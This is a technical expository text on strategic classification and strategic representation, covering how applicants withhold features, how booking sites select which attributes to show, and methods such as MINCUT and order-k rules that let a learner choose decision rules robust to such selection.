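If everyone reported everything, the college would accept the four kinds of applicant who are more likely than not to be suited, and it would be wrong about 25% of applicants. If it kept this rule when applicants could withhold information, those with a low SAT score and a high ACT score would send only the ACT score. The college would then accept these applicants, 70% of whom are unsuited, and its error rate would rise to 30%.

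The college has to either accept both these applicants and those who took only the ACT and did well, or reject both groups. Only 45% of the applicants in the two groups combined are suited, so it does better to reject them. Its error is then 27.5%, the lowest it can achieve. Applicants with only a high SAT score don't cause the same problem, because those who could imitate them by hiding a low ACT score are also worth accepting. The best rule is therefore to accept anyone with a high SAT score and ignore the ACT.

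This is hard on the applicants who took only the ACT and did well, because they have hidden nothing and 60% of them are suited. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data. They think this is partly inevitable, because a college that accepted people who showed it nothing would have to accept everyone.

### Truthful classifiers

A classifier f is *truthful* if no applicant can gain by withholding features. Formally, f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever an applicant with features x can report x′ by withholding some of them. The rule that accepts anyone with a high SAT score is truthful, but the rule for honest applicants isn't, because an applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score gains by hiding the SAT score.

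The college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers. For any classifier f, let its *induced function* f′ be the rule that accepts a full description if f would accept something an applicant with that description could show. Under f′, the college makes the applicant's best selection for her, so it accepts the same people as it would under f. The rule f′ is also truthful. If x can pass for x′ by hiding something, and x′ can pass for x″ by hiding more, then x can pass for x″ by hiding everything at once. An applicant with description x therefore has every way of getting in that an applicant with x′ has.

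Zhang and Conitzer proved that every classifier has a truthful equivalent exactly when "can pass for" chains together in this way. They give an example in which it doesn't. Half the applicants are unsuited and have description A, and the other half are suited and have description B. A can pass for B and B can pass for C, but A can't pass for C. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn to accept B and reject A. The unsuited applicants would then pass for B, and the rule would be right only half the time. If the college accepts only C, it makes no mistakes, because the suited applicants can show C and the unsuited can't. No truthful classifier can match this, because to admit the suited applicants it would have to accept B, and therefore A.

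The equivalence also holds only if applicants can show all their features. If a booking site can show only two of a hotel's features, a rule requiring full disclosure would be useless, because a hotel with three features couldn't comply.

### Finding the best rule with a minimum cut

The college now has to divide the possible descriptions into those it accepts and those it rejects. It must make as few mistakes as possible while ensuring that no applicant can turn a rejected description into an accepted one by withholding features. Krishnaswamy and colleagues' MINCUT method reduces this to the standard problem of finding a minimum cut in a network.

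The network has a source, a sink and a node for each description. A pipe runs from the source to each description x, with a capacity equal to the share of all applicants who have that description and are unsuited. Another pipe runs from x to the sink, with a capacity equal to the share who have that description and are suited. If an applicant with description x can present themselves as having x′, a pipe of infinite capacity runs from x to x′.

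A cut divides the nodes into two sides, one with the source and one with the sink. Its size is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the source's side to the sink's side. The college rejects the descriptions on the source's side and accepts those on the sink's side. The cut severs the pipe from the source to each accepted description, which adds the share of unsuited applicants wrongly accepted, and the pipe from each rejected description to the sink, which adds the share of suited applicants wrongly rejected. The size of the cut is therefore the college's error rate, unless the college rejects x but accepts some x′ that x could pass for. In that case the cut also severs a pipe of infinite capacity, so its size is infinite.

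Every finite cut therefore corresponds to a truthful classifier, and the smallest cut gives the one with the lowest error. No untruthful classifier does better, because every classifier has a truthful equivalent. Standard algorithms find the smallest cut in time polynomial in the number of descriptions.

In the college example, the rule for honest applicants would cut the infinite pipe from "low SAT, high ACT" to "high ACT only", because it rejects the first group and accepts the second. The college can avoid this by accepting the first group, which adds 5 percentage points to its error, or by rejecting the second, which adds 2.5. The minimum cut corresponds to rejecting the second group, since that adds less error.

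A college that doesn't know the true shares has to use the shares in its sample. MINCUT can then classify a new applicant only if she matches someone in the sample, with or without hiding features. Krishnaswamy and colleagues give an example with two features that can each take any value between 0 and 1. A new applicant with both features almost certainly matches nobody in the sample, even if she hides one, so MINCUT rejects her by default. Grouping the values into a few ranges makes matches more likely.

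### Combining classifiers by taking the best verdict

The HILL-CLIMBING method can classify applicants who match nobody in the sample. It relies on a proof that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a set of smaller classifiers that accepts an applicant if any one of them does. Each smaller classifier uses a fixed subset of the features and rejects anyone who is missing one of them. Withholding a feature can't help an applicant, because it only makes the classifiers that use that feature reject her. In the college example, a single classifier that uses only the SAT score is enough.

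The method starts by choosing the subsets and a standard type of classifier for the members, such as logistic regression. It then repeatedly retrains the members, one at a time. For each member, it sets aside everyone in the sample whom another member accepts, because the panel will accept them whatever this member does, and fits the member to the remaining people. The panel's mistakes on the people set aside stay the same, and its mistakes on the rest can't increase if the training finds the best fit. The number of mistakes is a whole number, so the improvement must eventually stop. In the tests, it usually stopped within five passes through the panel. The result may not be the best possible panel, because changing several members together might improve it even when changing any one of them wouldn't.

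A set of k features has 2^k subsets, so 15 features give 32,768. Under Krishnaswamy and colleagues' error bound, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of members. In practice, the method therefore has to use only a few important features or only small subsets.

### Logistic regression without negative weights

The third method can use many features at once. Ordinary logistic regression gives an applicant the score β0 + β1x1 + … + βkxk and accepts her if the score is at least 0. Krishnaswamy and colleagues count a missing feature as 0, rescale reported values so that none is negative, and require the weights β1 to βk to be zero or more. Hiding a feature therefore can't raise her score. To keep the weights from going negative, the algorithm resets any negative weight to zero after each training step. The published pseudocode also resets a negative β0 to zero,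 presumably by mistake, since the rule would then accept everyone.

The method has to ignore a feature that counts against an applicant, such as late payments, because it would need a negative weight. One remedy is to reverse the scale. If nobody has more than ten late payments, the lender can use ten minus the number of late payments. A clean record then counts as 10, while hiding the record counts as 0, the same as having ten late payments. This applies Milgrom's extreme scepticism to each feature separately. The alternative, which worked better in practice, is to divide the feature into ranges and give each range its own weight.

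### Tests on four credit datasets

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested all three methods on public records of credit decisions from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. A method that accepted nearly everyone could appear accurate on the original, unbalanced data, so they discarded cases at random until each dataset had equal numbers of both outcomes. The balanced sets ranged from 600 applicants for Germany to 13,272 for Taiwan.

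In the main tests, they deleted 20% of all feature values at random to imitate facts missing for innocent reasons. They trained each method on half of the applicants, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They measured accuracy first when applicants reported everything they had, and again when each applicant withheld features if doing so would get her accepted.

For comparison, they included two common ways of handling missing data. One fills each gap with the average or most common value. The other, reduced-feature modelling, trains a separate classifier for each combination of available features. The table shows accuracy with four features. Where there are two figures, the first is for full reporting and the second for strategic withholding. Each of the three truthful methods has the same accuracy in both cases.

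| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL-CLIMBING | .792 | .639 | .659 | .648 |
| MINCUT | .770 | .580 | .501 | .652 |
| Non-negative regression | .788 | .654 | .639 | .499 |
| Regression with gaps filled in | .796 → .791 | .663 → .580 | .714 → .660 | .670 → .618 |
| Reduced-feature regression | .808 → .545 | .631 → .508 | .670 → .511 | .665 → .590 |

Reduced-feature regression is the most accurate method on the Australian data when applicants report everything, but its accuracy falls to little better than chance when they withhold features. By hiding features, an applicant can choose which of the method's classifiers is applied to her, and one of them will often accept her. HILL-CLIMBING also gives applicants the best result from several classifiers, but it trains them together to account for this.

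Filling in the gaps works surprisingly well in Australia and Poland, matching HILL-CLIMBING even when applicants withhold features. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the filled-in values there happened to count against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything. This protection was luck, and with all the features, the same method fell from .802 to .701 in Australia and from .729 to .507 in Poland.

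MINCUT failed on the Polish data, where all four features were numerical and exact matches were rare. Grouping the values into ranges raised its accuracy from .501 to .692. With all the features, MINCUT was no better than chance on any of the four datasets, and grouping raised its accuracy to .550 at most. Non-negative regression failed in Taiwan, possibly because high values of all four features were bad signs, which the method had to ignore. Grouping raised its accuracy there from .499 to .646. With all the features and grouped values, non-negative regression was the best of the three methods on every dataset, and its accuracy reached .773 in Poland.

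Methods that protect against withholding perform worse if applicants are honest. On the Polish data with four features, HILL-CLIMBING scored .659, compared with .714 for regression with missing values filled in. The tests also made withholding as damaging as possible, because every simulated applicant knew the classifier and responded perfectly. But training was easier than it might be in practice, since nobody had strategically withheld anything from the records the methods learned from. Krishnaswamy and colleagues name this assumption as the first one to relax.

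### How many examples the learner needs

Zhang and Conitzer worked out how many examples such learning requires in general. They used the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, in which the learner must be fairly sure of getting close to the best rule in a class. Their method is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, but they count each rule's mistakes after people have responded to it. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the functions induced by these responses, not of the original rules.

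The induced functions can have a much lower VC dimension than the original rules. Suppose a bank's customers can understate their savings, by moving money elsewhere before the statement date, but can't overstate them. Whatever rule the bank uses, anyone with more savings than a customer it accepts can report the same amount as that customer and be accepted too. The bank therefore ends up accepting everyone above some minimum. The class of all possible rules has infinite VC dimension, but the class of induced functions has VC dimension 1.

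The VC dimension of the induced functions can also be much higher than that of the original rules. Rules that each accept just one description have a VC dimension of 1, but if a different set of people can present each description, the induced functions can accept almost any set of people. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that strategic responses can make a learnable problem unlearnable even when the rules and costs are very simple.

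Withholding is safer in this respect because if description A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Zhang and Conitzer prove that, under this condition, the VC dimension of the induced functions is at most the size of the largest set of descriptions in which none can pass for another, even if the learner considers every possible rule. They conclude that truthfulness itself gives some protection against overfitting.

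That protection may still be too weak to be useful. Suppose there are 20 possible attributes and the site can show any of those a hotel has. A hotel can pass for another only if it has all the other's attributes, so two hotels with different sets of exactly ten attributes can't pass for each other. There are 184,756 such kinds of hotel, and no larger group has this property. The limit is well below the total of about a million kinds, but forty stays are still far too few if the traveller considers every rule.

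### When someone else picks the samples

An applicant may be able to show everything, but a booking site has room for only a few photographs. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, had already studied a case closer to the site's. A professor wants the head of department to interview a candidate. The head has time to read only a few of the candidate's papers, which the professor chooses. The head commits to a rule first and knows how often good and weak candidates write excellent papers, so she doesn't have to learn this from data.

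Selection by an interested party can help the head. Suppose 5% of a good candidate's papers are excellent, compared with 0.5% of a weak candidate's. Each candidate has 50 papers, and the head reads one. She would learn little from a paper chosen at random, since even a good candidate's would usually not be excellent. If the professor chooses, he can show her an excellent paper for 92% of good candidates but only 22% of weak ones.

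The same arrangement fails when excellent papers are common. If 95% of a good candidate's papers are excellent and 5% of a weak candidate's are, a randomly chosen paper would distinguish the two well. But the professor can find an excellent paper for almost every good candidate and for 92% of weak ones.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the head add an irrelevant condition, for example about the 42nd letter of the paper. Suppose one paper in 20 meets it. The professor then has only two or three papers to choose from on average, instead of 50. He can find an excellent one among them for just over 90% of good candidates, but for only 12% of weak ones. Like the grouping rule in the hotel example, the condition leaves fewer chances to find something persuasive, which hurts weak candidates more than good ones. The head should choose the condition shortly before the decision, or candidates might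 write their papers to meet it.

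## 2022: the roles are reversed and the user commits first

The head of department knows how often good and weak candidates write excellent papers. But a traveller has only the hotels she remembers to learn from, and the site shows her only part of the next one. Nair and colleagues studied this combination. Their user sees a few true facts picked by an interested party, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, and has to learn her rule from examples, as in strategic classification.

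### The game

An item x is a set of at most n of the q possible attributes. A value function v gives each item a number, which can depend on combinations of attributes. An item is worthwhile if v(x) > 0, and its label y is 1 if it is worthwhile and −1 otherwise. Items arrive at random from a source whose probabilities the user doesn't know, but she has a sample of m past items from the same source, each with its full description and label.

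The user moves first. She commits to a choice function h, with h(z) = 1 if she will accept the representation z and h(z) = −1 if she will reject it. The system then responds to h by showing, for each item x,

φ_h(x) = argmax over z of h(z), where z ⊆ x and k1 ≤ |z| ≤ k2.

The condition z ⊆ x means that every attribute shown is true of the item, and |z| is the number of attributes shown. If the item contains a representation that the user accepts, the system shows it. If it contains several, the system can show any of them, because she accepts the item either way and her decision is equally right or wrong.

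The payoffs are

user: the probability that h(φ_h(x)) = y,

system: the probability that h(φ_h(x)) = 1.

The user gains when she chooses correctly, and the system gains whenever she accepts an item. Their interests therefore conflict only over bad items. For example, both gain when a booking site finds the one photograph that persuades her to book a hotel she will enjoy.

The system needs only h and the item in front of it to play this game well. In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the sender has to know what the receiver values, and both have to know the odds. In their conference slides, Nair and colleagues give the example of a hotel whose attributes include noodles, wine, a sunrise and a shrine. The site has reason to show the noodles and the wine to a user who chooses like a "foodie", and the sunrise and the shrine to one who chooses like a "tourist".

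Real sites have a lot of room for such choices. In *Tell Me What Is Good About This Property*, Wysoczanska, Beladev and colleagues (2023) describe a method for summarising hotel galleries on Booking.com, some of which contain hundreds of photographs. They selected nine per property, to match the site's setting at the time. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose nine photographs from a gallery of only 50. The model also covers sites that present a film through a few reviews or a video through a few frames.

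### What changes from strategic classification

In both games the learner moves first, but almost everything else is different.

| | Strategic classification | Strategic representation |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns the rule | the institution | the user |
| Who games it | the people it judges | the system |
| How they game it | by altering features | by hiding attributes |
| What the rule judges | a vector (a list of numbers) | a set of attributes |
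| What restrains them | the cost of each change | fixed limits: only true attributes, between k1 and k2 of them |

The fixed limits can be written as a cost in the model of Hardt and colleagues, where showing an allowed representation costs nothing and showing any other costs more than acceptance is worth. But their efficient algorithm requires separable costs, which in effect place all descriptions on a single scale, and the costs for fixed limits are not separable. Suppose one hotel has only a pool and another has only a sea view. The first can show "pool" but not "sea view", so "sea view" would have to be higher on the scale, but the second hotel would require the opposite order. Hardt and colleagues extended their method to costs that combine several scales, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of scales.

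The limit k2 can also rule out the full disclosure that Krishnaswamy and colleagues aimed for, so the user has to choose well despite omissions.

### Why the user moves first

The traveller can be treated as the leader in a game against a large company because she changes her habits slowly and the company reacts fast. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. Suppose a spam filter retrains every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. By the end of the week, the spammers' results depend almost entirely on how the filter reacted to their latest emails. They therefore do best to anticipate that reaction when choosing emails, which makes them the leaders. If the filter stayed the same for months, the spammers would adapt to it, and its owner would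 lead.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, provided that the gap in speed is large and both sides learn competently. They also cite ride-sharing drivers who lead a fast algorithm on purpose. The drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing software to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on.

On this view, the traveller leads only while the site chooses to react quickly. If the site fixed its way of selecting photographs for years, it would become the leader, and the game would be closer to Bayesian persuasion. Nair and colleagues say in a workshop version of their work that both orders deserve study.

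Airbnb's cover-photo software is fast enough to fit the model, since it ranks each listing's photographs afresh every day. But Guy and colleagues trained it on the clicks of many visitors and left tailoring to individual guests for future work. The software does respond to a guest's search filter. For seven filters, including pools, hot tubs and indoor fireplaces, it looks for a matching cover photo, so a guest who ticks "pool" has announced part of her rule and is shown the pool. If she privately decides to reject every hotel that doesn't show a quiet street, the software won't change its choices, because she is one guest among millions. So h is better understood here as the shared habits of many guests, which none of them can change alone. The software doesn't always give its best response even to those habits, because it picks a suitable photo at random about one time in ten to collect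 data.

A user who commits first may also have to give something up. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who commit to a way of responding to recommendations from an algorithm that maximises the time they spend. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 20 minutes on average and useful ones for 10. If she watches whatever the algorithm offers, it will offer the tempting ones. To change that, she has to refuse them more than half the time and give up whatever enjoyment they would have brought. Shirali finds that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up serving the algorithm's goal, even though they move first. How far ahead a user must look depends partly on other users, because the algorithm uses their behaviour to interpret hers. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click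 to show disinterest, can considerably reduce how far ahead she must look. In strategic representation, the user doesn't have to go through a period of sacrifice, because her payoff counts only the choices she makes after the system has responded.

Some evidence suggests that people try to influence algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment with a custom music player, which Shirali cites as part of the empirical support for this behaviour. But trying to influence later recommendations is very different from fixing a rule and keeping to it.

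Both sides may also still be learning. In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) analyse a leader and a follower who each learn from the noisy rewards of their own past actions. They prove that no pair of learning methods can guarantee that both sides' average payoffs will approach those of the leader-follower equilibrium. One cause is that the follower's early experiments mislead the leader, who does better to wait until the follower has partly settled. The user in strategic representation is in a stronger position than this leader, because she knows what the system is trying to achieve and can work out its response in advance. But her calculation is correct only if the system has already learned her rule.

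### The naive user

Nair and colleagues compare three types of user, who differ in how much data and computation they use to choose h. The *naive user* uses neither. She treats the representation as if it were the whole item and sets h(z) = sign(v(z)), so she accepts "pool" if a hotel with a pool and nothing else would be worthwhile.

Their main example has two attributes, and the system shows exactly one. If the attributes are a pool and a nightclub next door, there are three kinds of hotel:

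- {pool} is good and has probability e/2.
- {pool, nightclub} is bad and has probability 1 − e.
- {nightclub} is bad and has probability e/2.

The naive user accepts "pool" and rejects "nightclub". The site therefore shows the pool whenever there is one, and she books every hotel of the second kind. She is right only about the other two kinds, so her payoff is e, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. If e is 0.02, she chooses correctly 2% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin, and the site gets a booking 99% of the time.

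With one attribute shown, there are only four possible rules.

| The user accepts | Kinds of hotel she ends up accepting | Chance of being right | If e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 1 − e/2 | 99% |
| "pool" (the naive rule) | both kinds with a pool | e | 2% |
| "nightclub" | both kinds with a nightclub | 0 | 0% |
| either | all three | e/2 | 1% |

Rejecting everything is the best rule when e is below 2/3. The L-principle implies that the user must misjudge either the good hotels or those with both attributes, so she does best to misjudge the rarer kind. Above 2/3, good hotels outnumber those with both attributes, and the naive rule is best.

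If the site picked the attribute at random, the naive user would see the nightclub in half of the hotels that have both. With e at 0.02, she would be right 51% of the time. Seeing only one attribute would therefore lower her accuracy by 49 percentage points, and the site's strategic selection lowers it by another 49.

Nair and colleagues add a second example in which every item has two attributes and the system shows only one of them. The naive user's payoff can be arbitrarily small in this example too.

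Naivety can also lead to too few bookings. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the traveller wants at least three of five features, but the site can show only two. A naive user, in the sense used here, assumes the hotel has only those two. She therefore rejects every hotel, including all 16 good kinds, whichever two features the site shows to persuade her.

### When naivety does no harm

Nair and colleagues also consider a *benevolent* system, which shows a representation that leads the user to the correct decision whenever the item contains one. In the pool example, it would show the nightclub for every hotel that has both attributes. The naive user would then be right every time and do slightly better than someone who rejected everything.

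Their lemma states that the naive approach maximises the user's payoff if the system is benevolent. They offer it as a reason why someone who believes the system is benevolent might take this approach, without suggesting that naive users do believe this. The proof establishes less than the lemma's wording suggests. It shows that no truthful system could serve a naive user better than the benevolent one, but not that naivety is her best rule.

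In the five-feature example, naivety isn't safe even with a benevolent site. A naive user rejects every pair of features, so the site can't get her to accept a good hotel, and she is still right about only 16 of the 32 kinds. Suppose instead that she accepts whenever she sees two features, and that the site may show fewer than two. A benevolent site can then show two features for every good hotel and at most one for every bad hotel, and she is right about all 32 kinds. Her rule works as a code between two parties who want the same thing. A naive user can't use such a code because she reads each representation literally. Naivety is perfectly safe with a benevolent system only if every item contains a representation that, taken alone, has the same label as the whole item.

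A naive user also never accepts a bad hotel if no attribute counts as a drawback, meaning that adding attributes never turns a good hotel into a bad one. Any representation that is good enough by itself then comes from a good hotel, however the site chose it. Her only mistakes are rejecting good hotels whose merits don't fit within k2 attributes.

Real systems can be designed for aims that fit neither the strategic nor the benevolent model. The method of Wysoczanska and colleagues is designed to select photographs that are varied, representative of the gallery and relevant to a type of traveller, such as couples or skiers. It sorts the relevant photographs into groups and picks from each the one that best matches a topic in those travellers' reviews. The procedure does not reward hiding drawbacks, but it chooses from photographs that the owners uploaded, and few owners are likely to upload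 one that shows a drawback such as the nightclub.

### The agnostic user

The *agnostic user* ignores the representation the system shows her, so the system can't manipulate her. She calculates the share of good items in her sample. She accepts everything if the share is clearly above one half and rejects everything if it is clearly below. Otherwise she tosses a coin.

If μ is the true share of good items, her payoff approaches the larger of μ and 1 − μ as the sample grows. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as many past items. To state the guarantee exactly, Nair and colleagues choose a small number δ, which can be as low as 2/(2 + √m), and define "clearly" as a margin of

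τ = δ/(2(1 − δ)) + √(2 log(1/δ)/m).

If the share in the sample is at least 1/2 + τ, her expected payoff is at least (1 − δ)μ. If it is at most 1/2 − τ, her expected payoff is at least (1 − δ)(1 − μ). If it is between these two thresholds, she flips a coin, and her expected payoff is exactly 1/2.

The guarantee is weaker for finite samples than in the limit. The theorem requires δ to be below 1/8, so it covers only samples of more than 196 items and does not apply to a traveller with 40 stays. With 400 stays and the smallest δ, the margin is about 0.16, so she tosses a coin whenever between 34% and 66% of her past hotels were good. Outside that range, the theorem guarantees her about 91% of the larger share. With 10,000 stays, the margin falls to about 0.04 and the guarantee rises to 98%.

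These figures reflect the method of proof more than the difficulty of the task. If 70% of all hotels are good, the chance that most of a traveller's forty stays were bad is less than 1%. She could also ignore the coin and follow the majority in her sample. That would do at least as well on average, because a sample is more likely to lean towards the true majority than away from it.

In the pool example, an agnostic user with enough data rejects everything and is right with probability 1 − e/2, the best possible result when e is small. She does well there because almost every hotel is bad. When good and bad items are equally common, her guarantee is no better than a coin toss, however informative the representations are. In the five-feature example, she classifies 16 of the 32 kinds of hotel correctly, as many as the naive user, while the grouping rule classifies 28 correctly.

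### The strategic user

The *strategic user* knows that the system will respond to her rule, and chooses the rule with that response in mind. Ideally, she would pick the h in her class H that minimises

the probability that h(φ_h(x)) ≠ y.

The user doesn't know the probabilities, so she uses empirical risk minimisation, scoring each rule on what the system would have shown her in response to it.

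In the pool example, the strategic user would try all four rules in the table. With e at 0.02, a large sample would lead her to reject everything, like the agnostic user. Now suppose e is 0.8, so that 40% of hotels have only a pool, 20% have both attributes and 40% have only a nightclub. Most hotels are still bad, so the agnostic user still rejects everything and is right 60% of the time. The strategic user finds that accepting "pool" would have made her right 80% of the time. This rule failed the naive user badly when e was 0.02, and the strategic user adopts it now only because most of the hotels with a pool in her past stays had no nightclub.

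Trying every rule is practical only in such small examples. With 20 attributes and two shown at a time, there are 190 possible representations. Each can be accepted or rejected, so there are 2^190 choice functions, or more than 10^57. The strategic user therefore needs another way to find a good rule.

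## 2022: how a user can learn a rule that withstands selection

The strategic user can find a good rule among 10^57 without trying them all, because the system's best response follows a simple pattern. If hotel B has all of hotel A's attributes and some others, a booking site can show any facts about B that it can show about A. So if the traveller's rule leads her to accept A, it also leads her to accept B. A rule with this property is called *monotone*, meaning that adding attributes to an item she accepts never makes her reject it.

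Her choice function doesn't have to be monotone. She can accept when shown "balcony, sea view" and reject when shown "balcony, sea view, building noise". But if a hotel has all three features, the site won't show her the noise, so the induced function, which gives her decision on each full item, accepts both {balcony, sea view} and {balcony, sea view, building noise}. No rule can make her accept the first hotel and reject the second. If only the first is good, the two form an L in Glazer and Rubinstein's sense, and she has to misjudge one of them.

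Requiring the site to show at least two attributes wouldn't help, since it can show the balcony and the view.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call this condition truthfulness. It is the only limit on their college's rules, because applicants can show everything they have. If the site could also show everything, a traveller who knew how common each kind of hotel was could use their minimum-cut method to find the best monotone rule. If the site can show only k2 attributes, there is a second limit. Every hotel she accepts must have some set of at most k2 attributes that is enough to persuade her. For example, a rule that accepts hotels with at least three of five features is monotone, but she can't enforce it when the site can show only two.

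Monotonicity alone rules out most tastes. With four possible attributes, there are 16 kinds of hotel, which a traveller could divide into good and bad in 65,536 ways, and only 168 of these are monotone.

### Making "quiet" an attribute

As with the nightclub, an attribute that rules out the drawback would help. If the site records "quiet" for hotels without building noise, the good hotel becomes {balcony, sea view, quiet} and the bad one remains {balcony, sea view, building noise}. Neither set contains the other, so a monotone rule can separate them. But the traveller can require all three good attributes only if the site has room to show them. If it can show only two, "quiet" takes one of the two places, so she might accept "sea view, quiet" and put up with some hotels that have no balcony.

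Logicians use the same device. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which founded PAC learning, removes "not" from certain formulas by giving each negated fact a new name. A learner who sees every fact can do this without help. The traveller can add "quiet" to the records of her past stays, but a rule that relies on it is useless unless the site can show "quiet" for future hotels. The site also has to apply the label consistently, because she will reject a quiet hotel that lacks it along with the noisy ones.

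If the site recorded every attribute as either present or absent, all hotels would have the same number of entries, and no hotel's entries would contain another's. Monotonicity would then rule nothing out, and the only remaining constraint would be the limit on how much the site can show.

### Rules made from a list of combinations

Nair and colleagues build the user's rules from combinations of k attributes. They begin with a general form, the *k-order function*, which gives a weight w to every combination of at most k attributes and adds up the weights of those in the representation:

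h(z) = sign(Σ w(z′)), where the sum runs over all z′ ⊆ z with |z′| ≤ k.

They then allow only two weights, a positive weight a+ and a negative weight a− between −1 and 0. A combination of exactly k attributes gets either a+ or a−, and every smaller combination gets a−. The positive weight is larger than the number of non-empty combinations of up to k attributes in the largest possible item, so a single a+ outweighs all the a− weights that could accompany it combined.

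Suppose no hotel has more than three attributes and k is 2. A hotel then has at most three single attributes and three pairs, so a+ has to exceed 6. Let a+ be 7 and a− be −0.5, and let "balcony, sea view" be the only pair with the positive weight. If the site shows exactly this pair, the total is 7 for the pair minus 0.5 each for the two single attributes and the empty set, which is 5.5, so the traveller accepts. If the site shows "balcony, pool", all four weights are negative, so the total is −2 and she rejects.

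The weights simply encode a list of combinations of k attributes. The user accepts a representation if it contains at least one combination on the list. Below, "order-k rule" means a rule of this kind. Four possible attributes form six pairs, so there are 2^6 = 64 order-2 rules.

### The same list works on the full item

The central structural result, Theorem 4.6, is that the function induced by an order-k rule has the same weights as the rule but sums them over the full item instead of the representation. So the user ends up accepting an item exactly when it contains one of the combinations on her list.

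The proof has two halves. If she accepts some representation of an item, the representation contains a listed combination, and so does the item, because the site shows only true attributes. Conversely, if an item contains a listed combination, the site can show that combination as long as k is no larger than k2. If k is smaller than the minimum k1, the site adds other attributes of the item until it has shown k1, and she still accepts. This half assumes that every item has at least k1 attributes.

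The result depends on having only two weights. Suppose k is 1 and the traveller gives a pool a weight of 1 and a nightclub a weight of −2. A hotel with both has a total of −1, so under the formula she would reject it if she saw both features. But the site shows only the pool, so the total is 1 and she accepts. The two-weight rules avoid this problem because no feature the site could hide would count against the hotel.

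This makes learning much easier. To find out how an order-k rule would have performed on a past stay, the user only has to check whether the hotel had a listed combination, not work out what the site would have shown her. She also makes the same decisions about future hotels as she would if she saw every attribute. Out of self-interest, the site even saves her some work by searching each hotel for a listed combination and showing it to her if there is one.

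### Whether such lists are enough

Nair and colleagues state in Lemma 4.2 that for any choice function, some order-k rule with k at most k2 leads to the same decisions, so a user who considers only order-k rules doesn't miss a better rule of another kind. The claim needs a condition, and the printed proof contains a mistake.

Suppose a site may show one or two of a hotel's attributes, and a traveller accepts only two representations, "sauna" and "pool, gym". The proof sets k to 2, the size of the largest accepted representation that doesn't contain a smaller accepted one. It then lists only the accepted representations of that size, which leaves "pool, gym". The traveller's original rule accepts a hotel with a sauna and a garden, because the site shows just the sauna, but the new list would exclude it.

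The list should instead include every pair that contains an accepted representation, namely "pool, gym" and every pair that includes a sauna. The sauna-and-garden hotel is then accepted, as before. Nair and colleagues use the correct construction in their proof of a later theorem.

The corrected list rejects a hotel whose only attribute is a sauna, because that hotel has no pair of attributes. A list of single attributes can't reproduce the original rule either. To accept hotels with both a pool and a gym, it would have to include the pool or the gym, and it would then also accept hotels that have only that one. Lemma 4.2 is therefore true only if every item has at least k attributes. This is a mild condition for a hotel with hundreds of photographs, but the example with a single pool or nightclub violates it for k = 2.

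The same condition affects Lemma 4.4, which states that each class of rules contains the one before it. This would mean that a user who looks for pairs can do everything she could do with single attributes. For decisions about representations, the lemma is false whenever the site may show fewer than k attributes. An order-1 rule can accept "balcony" by itself, but every order-2 rule rejects a representation with only one attribute. The printed proof doesn't address this, since it shows only that the larger class contains a rule that the smaller one lacks.

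The statement does hold for induced functions if every item has at least k attributes and the site can show k of them. The traveller can replace "balcony" on her list with every pair that includes a balcony. Any hotel with a balcony and at least one other attribute has such a pair, so her decisions stay the same.

A simpler remedy is to let the list contain combinations of any size up to k. The traveller could then list "sauna" and "pool, gym" directly, and any list allowed for one value of k would also be allowed for every larger value. The proof of Theorem 4.6 works for such lists too, and the learning algorithm needs only a small change.

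### The algorithm

The algorithm takes the user's sample and her choice of k, and returns an order-k rule. It has five steps:

1. Divide the sample into good items and bad items.
2. Write down every combination of k attributes that occurs in at least one item in the sample.
3. Go through the bad items, and delete every combination that any of them contains.
4. Go through the good items, and put every remaining combination that any of them contains on the final list.
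5. Give the combinations on the final list the weight a+ and all others the weight a−.

In step 5, the program stores only the final list, in a hash table where it can look up any combination quickly, and treats any combination missing from the table as having the weight a−. The published pseudocode also records how often each item occurs and which bad items caused each deletion, but no later step uses this information.

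Suppose a traveller remembers two good hotels and two bad ones. One good hotel had a balcony, a sea view and a pool, and the other had a balcony, a sea view and a restaurant. One bad hotel had a balcony, a pool and a restaurant, and the other had a sea view and a pool. With k = 2, each of the six possible pairs of features occurs in at least one of these hotels.

| Pair | In a good hotel? | In a bad hotel? | Result |
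|---|---|---|---|
| balcony, sea view | yes, both | no | listed |
| sea view, restaurant | yes, one | no | listed |
| balcony, pool | yes, one | yes | deleted |
| balcony, restaurant | yes, one | yes | deleted |
| sea view, pool | yes, one | yes | deleted |
| pool, restaurant | no | yes | deleted |

Her rule is now to accept a hotel if the site shows her both a balcony and a sea view, or both a sea view and a restaurant. This rule would have been right about all four past hotels, because each good hotel has at least one of these pairs, which the site could have shown to persuade her, and the bad hotels have neither.

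The evidence is stronger for the pair "balcony, sea view" than for "sea view, restaurant". Every rule that fits the sample must include "balcony, sea view", because that is the only surviving pair in the hotel with the pool. The pair "sea view, restaurant" survives only because she has never stayed at a bad hotel that had both. The one good hotel with this pair also had a balcony, which may be the real reason she liked it.

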